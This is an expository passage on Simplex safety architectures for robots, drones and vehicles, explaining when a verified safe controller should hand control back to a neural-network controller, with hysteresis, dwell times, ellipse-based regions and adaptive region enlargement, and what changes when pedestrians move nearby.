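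That test showed no sign of rapid switching, however. Safe controllers intervened only about once an hour, and the advanced controllers had control more than 96% of the time. This is probably because the drone was usually heading past buildings, whereas the network in the example keeps driving at the wall.

### A smaller region for the way back

A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 avoids switching rapidly back and forth around a single temperature. Engineers call the gap between the two switching points *hysteresis*. SOTER's battery module has a similar gap. It lands the drone when the charge is barely enough for a landing and returns control to the advanced controller only when the charge is above 85%.

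Engineers can calculate how far the robot should be from the wall before the network regains control. For the network to keep control for at least τ seconds after each return, the safer region must be R(φ_safe, τ + Δ). The extra Δ is needed because the last check within the τ seconds still looks 2Δ ahead. If τ is half a second, a robot at rest must be 27 centimetres from the wall instead of 3. The network then drives the robot towards the wall for half a second before the safe controller takes over. The safe controller stops the robot 8 centimetres from the wall and reverses it 19 centimetres, so the cycle continues but much more slowly.

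Other designs estimate this margin from a function h that is positive where the safe controller can still keep the system safe. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, return control when

h ≥ mη|ḣ|

where η is the length of a time step and ḣ is the present rate of change of h. If this rate continued, h would stay positive for m steps. They settled for a heuristic because the rule for returning control doesn't affect safety. It doesn't guarantee the m steps, since the advanced controller may change the rate as soon as it takes over. A robot standing 1 centimetre from a wall has a rate of zero and passes the test for any m. A second condition requires each variable to stay within its limits for m steps under any commands, but a robot can be within its limits and already unable to stop. Damare and colleagues note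 that using the highest possible rate would guarantee the m steps, at the price of leaving the safe controller in charge for longer than desired.

In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot in a group runs its own Simplex system and returns control to its advanced controller when h exceeds mλ for every neighbour. Here λ is the most that h could fall in one step under the worst actions of both robots. The paper concludes that no new intervention can occur for at least m steps.

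That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the rule calculates λ at the moment of return and the worst-case rate rises as two robots approach each other. With the paper's figures for a flock of robots and m = 5, two robots with no relative motion pass the test when they are 1.26 units farther apart than the required minimum. If both then accelerate towards each other, the next intervention comes after three steps. Using the largest λ over all states the robots could reach in m steps would restore the guarantee.

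In a simulated flock of 15 robots, the safe controllers were in control only 2.47% of the time and no two robots came too close. The same rule worked less smoothly in a simulated power network, where the voltage repeatedly rose towards its limit, the safe controller lowered it, and the advanced controller took over again. Each handover caused a sudden change in voltage. Hysteresis makes such cycles less frequent, but it can't end them while the advanced controller keeps pushing towards the limit.

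### Waiting for a fixed time

A *dwell time* is a minimum period for which one controller must remain in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) used one for a parcel robot on a pavement 2 metres wide. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The advanced controller is a neural network, and the safe controller steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

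To find where the safe controller works, the team simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. A run counted as a success if the robot came within 0.1 metres of the path and stayed there for 1.5 seconds. In the region of starting states that always succeeded, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The team reduced this limit to 0.631 metres because the robot can travel 0.05 metres in one control period. The slowest recovery from the remaining states took 12.45 seconds, which the team used as the dwell time.

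The network is in charge only if two conditions hold:

- The robot's state lies in the reduced region.
- At least 12.45 seconds have passed since the last switch to the safe controller.

The team tested the design in simulation, running each controller 30 times on a track with right-angled corners. They also included a network whose training they had stopped early so that it would drive badly.

| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
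|---|---|---|
| Safe controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Trained network in the Simplex system | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Badly trained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Badly trained network in the Simplex system | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

The Simplex system kept the robot within 1 metre, but it was hardly faster than the safe controller alone. The sides of the track were 7.5 and 10 metres long, and at half a metre per second the robot covered about 6 metres during the dwell time. If a corner triggered an intervention, the network got control back only for the last part of the next side, shortly before another corner. The system lost almost no speed on a gently curving track, where the trained network rarely triggered an intervention.

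The dwell time is long because it comes from the slowest of more than a million simulated recoveries. A robot that is back on its path after two seconds still has to wait another ten. Jäger and colleagues suggest an *average* dwell time, which would allow some quick switches if the average interval between switches is long enough. The greatest distance, 0.94 metres, exceeds the 0.681 metres from the simulations because the random paths had no corners that sharp.

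Musau and colleagues' racing car instead returned control only after the advanced controller's commands had passed the safety check for 1.5 seconds, or 30 checks. This tests the advanced controller's own commands, so a network that kept commanding full throttle at a nearby wall would not get control back. But the safe controller usually keeps the car in easy states during the test, and passing 30 checks in the middle of the track is weak evidence that the network will handle the next bend safely. Damare and colleagues go further and retrain the network while the safe controller is in charge, so that the network is less likely to repeat its mistake.

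### Returning inside an ellipse

The successor to the path-tracking design has no fixed dwell time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the robot's state by its distance from the path and its heading error. At design time, they compute two kinds of region for each safe controller.

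The smaller set is an ellipse around zero error in which the controller reliably reduces the error for any permitted path curvature. The larger sets each apply to a narrow range of curvature and contain the states from which the controller can bring the robot into the ellipse within 3.5 seconds while keeping it within 1 metre of the path.

During the drive, the software estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses the region of states that are safe for every curvature range it may meet there. The advanced controller loses control when its command would take the robot out of this region for every available safe controller. It gets control back when

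V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ α·c

Here x is the state, P is a matrix that sets the shape of the ellipse, c sets its size, and α is a number up to 1 that shrinks it. Because V is quadratic, α = 0.8 shrinks the ellipse to 89% of its width in every direction.

In simulations that followed the same equations as the analysis, the team reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Recovery took 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average, depending on the safe controllers, and never more than 4.45 seconds. These figures come from a different robot and different controllers, but they give a rough idea of how much of the fixed 12.45 seconds may have been unnecessary.

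Looking one control period ahead was enough in those simulations but not on the real robot, whose wheels slip and motors respond late. The team drove it around circles of three sizes with three sets of safe controllers and injected 5 to 10 faults in each of the nine combinations.

| Prediction horizon | Interventions | Interventions in which the robot strayed over 1 m | Greatest distance from the path |
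|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Only the longest horizon kept the robot within 1 metre in every test. The team found that horizon by trial, so the proof for the simplified equations doesn't show that it is long enough elsewhere.

At 0.5 seconds, the safe controllers intervened 25 to 28 times per test on the largest circle, although there were at most 10 faults. Some faults probably caused several interventions each. False alarms may also have contributed, since the team traced one brief intervention to a jump in the planned path.

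Jäger and colleagues compared α = 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in another simulator and found no systematic effect on the robot's distance from the path. They explain that the larger region extends well beyond the ellipse, which leaves a gap between the two switching points even without shrinking. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the number of handovers, so the test doesn't show whether a smaller α would prevent rapid switching. The design also has no proof, comparable to P3, that the advanced controller can't take the robot from the ellipse out of the larger region within some minimum time.

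The design worked well in three runs on an urban test track with a neural network controlling the robot. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed one intervention per run, lasting about a second.

### Enlarging the recoverable region

Some interventions are unnecessary because the computed region is too small. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, a project led from Graz University of Technology, start with a small proven region and enlarge it while the system runs. When the advanced controller's command would lead outside the region, the software proceeds as follows:

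1. It computes what the safe controller would do from the new state. If the safe controller can keep the system safe forever, the software adds the new state and its surroundings to the region and allows the command.
2. Otherwise, it may search for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. If it finds one, it adds the patch to the safe controller and allows the command.
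3. If both steps fail, the safe controller takes over.

In the paper's introductory example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the advanced controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The proven region initially runs from −1 to 2. One new proof extends it to 4, and two patches then extend it to 6 and to 8, the true limit.

Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap required many new proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Each proof takes up to a second, while the ordinary check takes about 10 milliseconds. A vehicle that can't wait that long can use its safe controller and complete the proof in the background for next time.

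Larger additions to the region are harder to prove safe, so the size of each attempted addition affects how often the safe controller intervenes. With small additions, the safe controller intervened 123 times in 7.5 laps, and the software enlarged the region 2,945 times. With additions four times as wide, the safe controller intervened 268 times, and the software enlarged the region only 803 times.

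Enlarging the region doesn't prevent rapid switching at its final edge. The method has no separate return region, so the advanced controller resumes as soon as its next command passes the check. In a test with two water tanks, one advanced controller kept adding water. The region soon stopped growing, and control then switched rapidly between the two controllers while the tanks were nearly full. A system that needs both fewer interventions and less rapid switching would have to combine enlargement with hysteresis.

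### Which remedies work around people

These remedies work for fixed obstacles because a state that was safe a minute ago is still safe. The path-tracking regions describe only the robot's position relative to its path. A robot exactly on its path, in the middle of the ellipse, may have a pedestrian 30 centimetres in front of it, and the software would still return control to the advanced controller unless a separate monitor intervened.

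A dwell time has the same weakness, because the aisle may be empty throughout the wait and occupied when it ends. The 12.45 seconds are long enough for the robot to return to its path, but a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover almost 19 metres in that time. A run of safe proposals is evidence about the advanced controller and the people in view at the time, but not about someone still behind a shelf.

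Enlargement can work if the software stores its proofs in terms of the distance and relative speed between the robot and the person, because a proof about a place on the map is out of date once someone walks there.

Hysteresis adapts best to settings without an exact environment model, because engineers can use the top speed of everyone nearby to calculate the extra distance required before returning control. The distributed design similarly uses robots' known limits on speed and acceleration. But its proof also requires every robot to run the same software and take half of the responsibility for avoiding each collision, and pedestrians don't meet those requirements.

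### What a dynamic safer region has to supply

When obstacles can move, the definition of the safer region needs a bound on their motion, a guaranteed minimum time before the next intervention, and a condition under which control eventually returns. A small change to SOTER's definition covers the first two. The safer region becomes the set of states from which the robot cannot leave the safe region within τ + Δ, whatever its commands and however the obstacles move within their bounds.

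Suppose the robot with the good brakes uses the safe region for passive safety, and people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. The table shows how much free space the robot needs before it may set off from rest. The last column gives the chance that nobody is within that distance, assuming people are at random positions in an open hall, with an average of one person per 50 square metres.

| Guaranteed time before the next intervention | Gap to a wall | Gap to a person | Chance that nobody is that close |
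|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (SOTER's choice) | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 99% |
| 0.5 s | 0.27 m | 1.62 m | 85% |
| 1 s | 0.91 m | 3.38 m | 49% |
| 2 s | 3.31 m | 8.03 m | 2% |

A longer guarantee means fewer switches but also fewer opportunities to return control. With a two-second guarantee, the safe controller would be in control almost all the time in this hall. Part of the distance required to return control comes from assuming that the advanced controller may apply full throttle throughout. If a verified limiter holds the robot to 0.5 metres per second for those two seconds, the required gap to a person falls from 8.03 to 4.51 metres, and the chance of having that gap rises from 2% to 28%. Most of the remaining distance allows for the person's possible movement, which no change to the robot's software can reduce.

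The third requirement is a weaker guarantee that replaces condition P2b, which no safe controller can meet if people may stand in front of the robot or follow it. If nobody comes within 3.38 metres of the stopped robot for one decision period, the advanced controller resumes control and keeps it for at least a second. Engineers can prove this from the robot's braking and acceleration and people's top walking speed, provided the robot can see that far in every direction a person could come from.

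How often the condition holds depends on the building. In a corridor that empties between shifts, the robot may wait a few minutes. At a packing station where someone is always within 3 metres, the robot would never return control under this rule. Engineers would have to accept a shorter guarantee there, limit the robot's speed, or give it a safe controller good enough to do the job alone.
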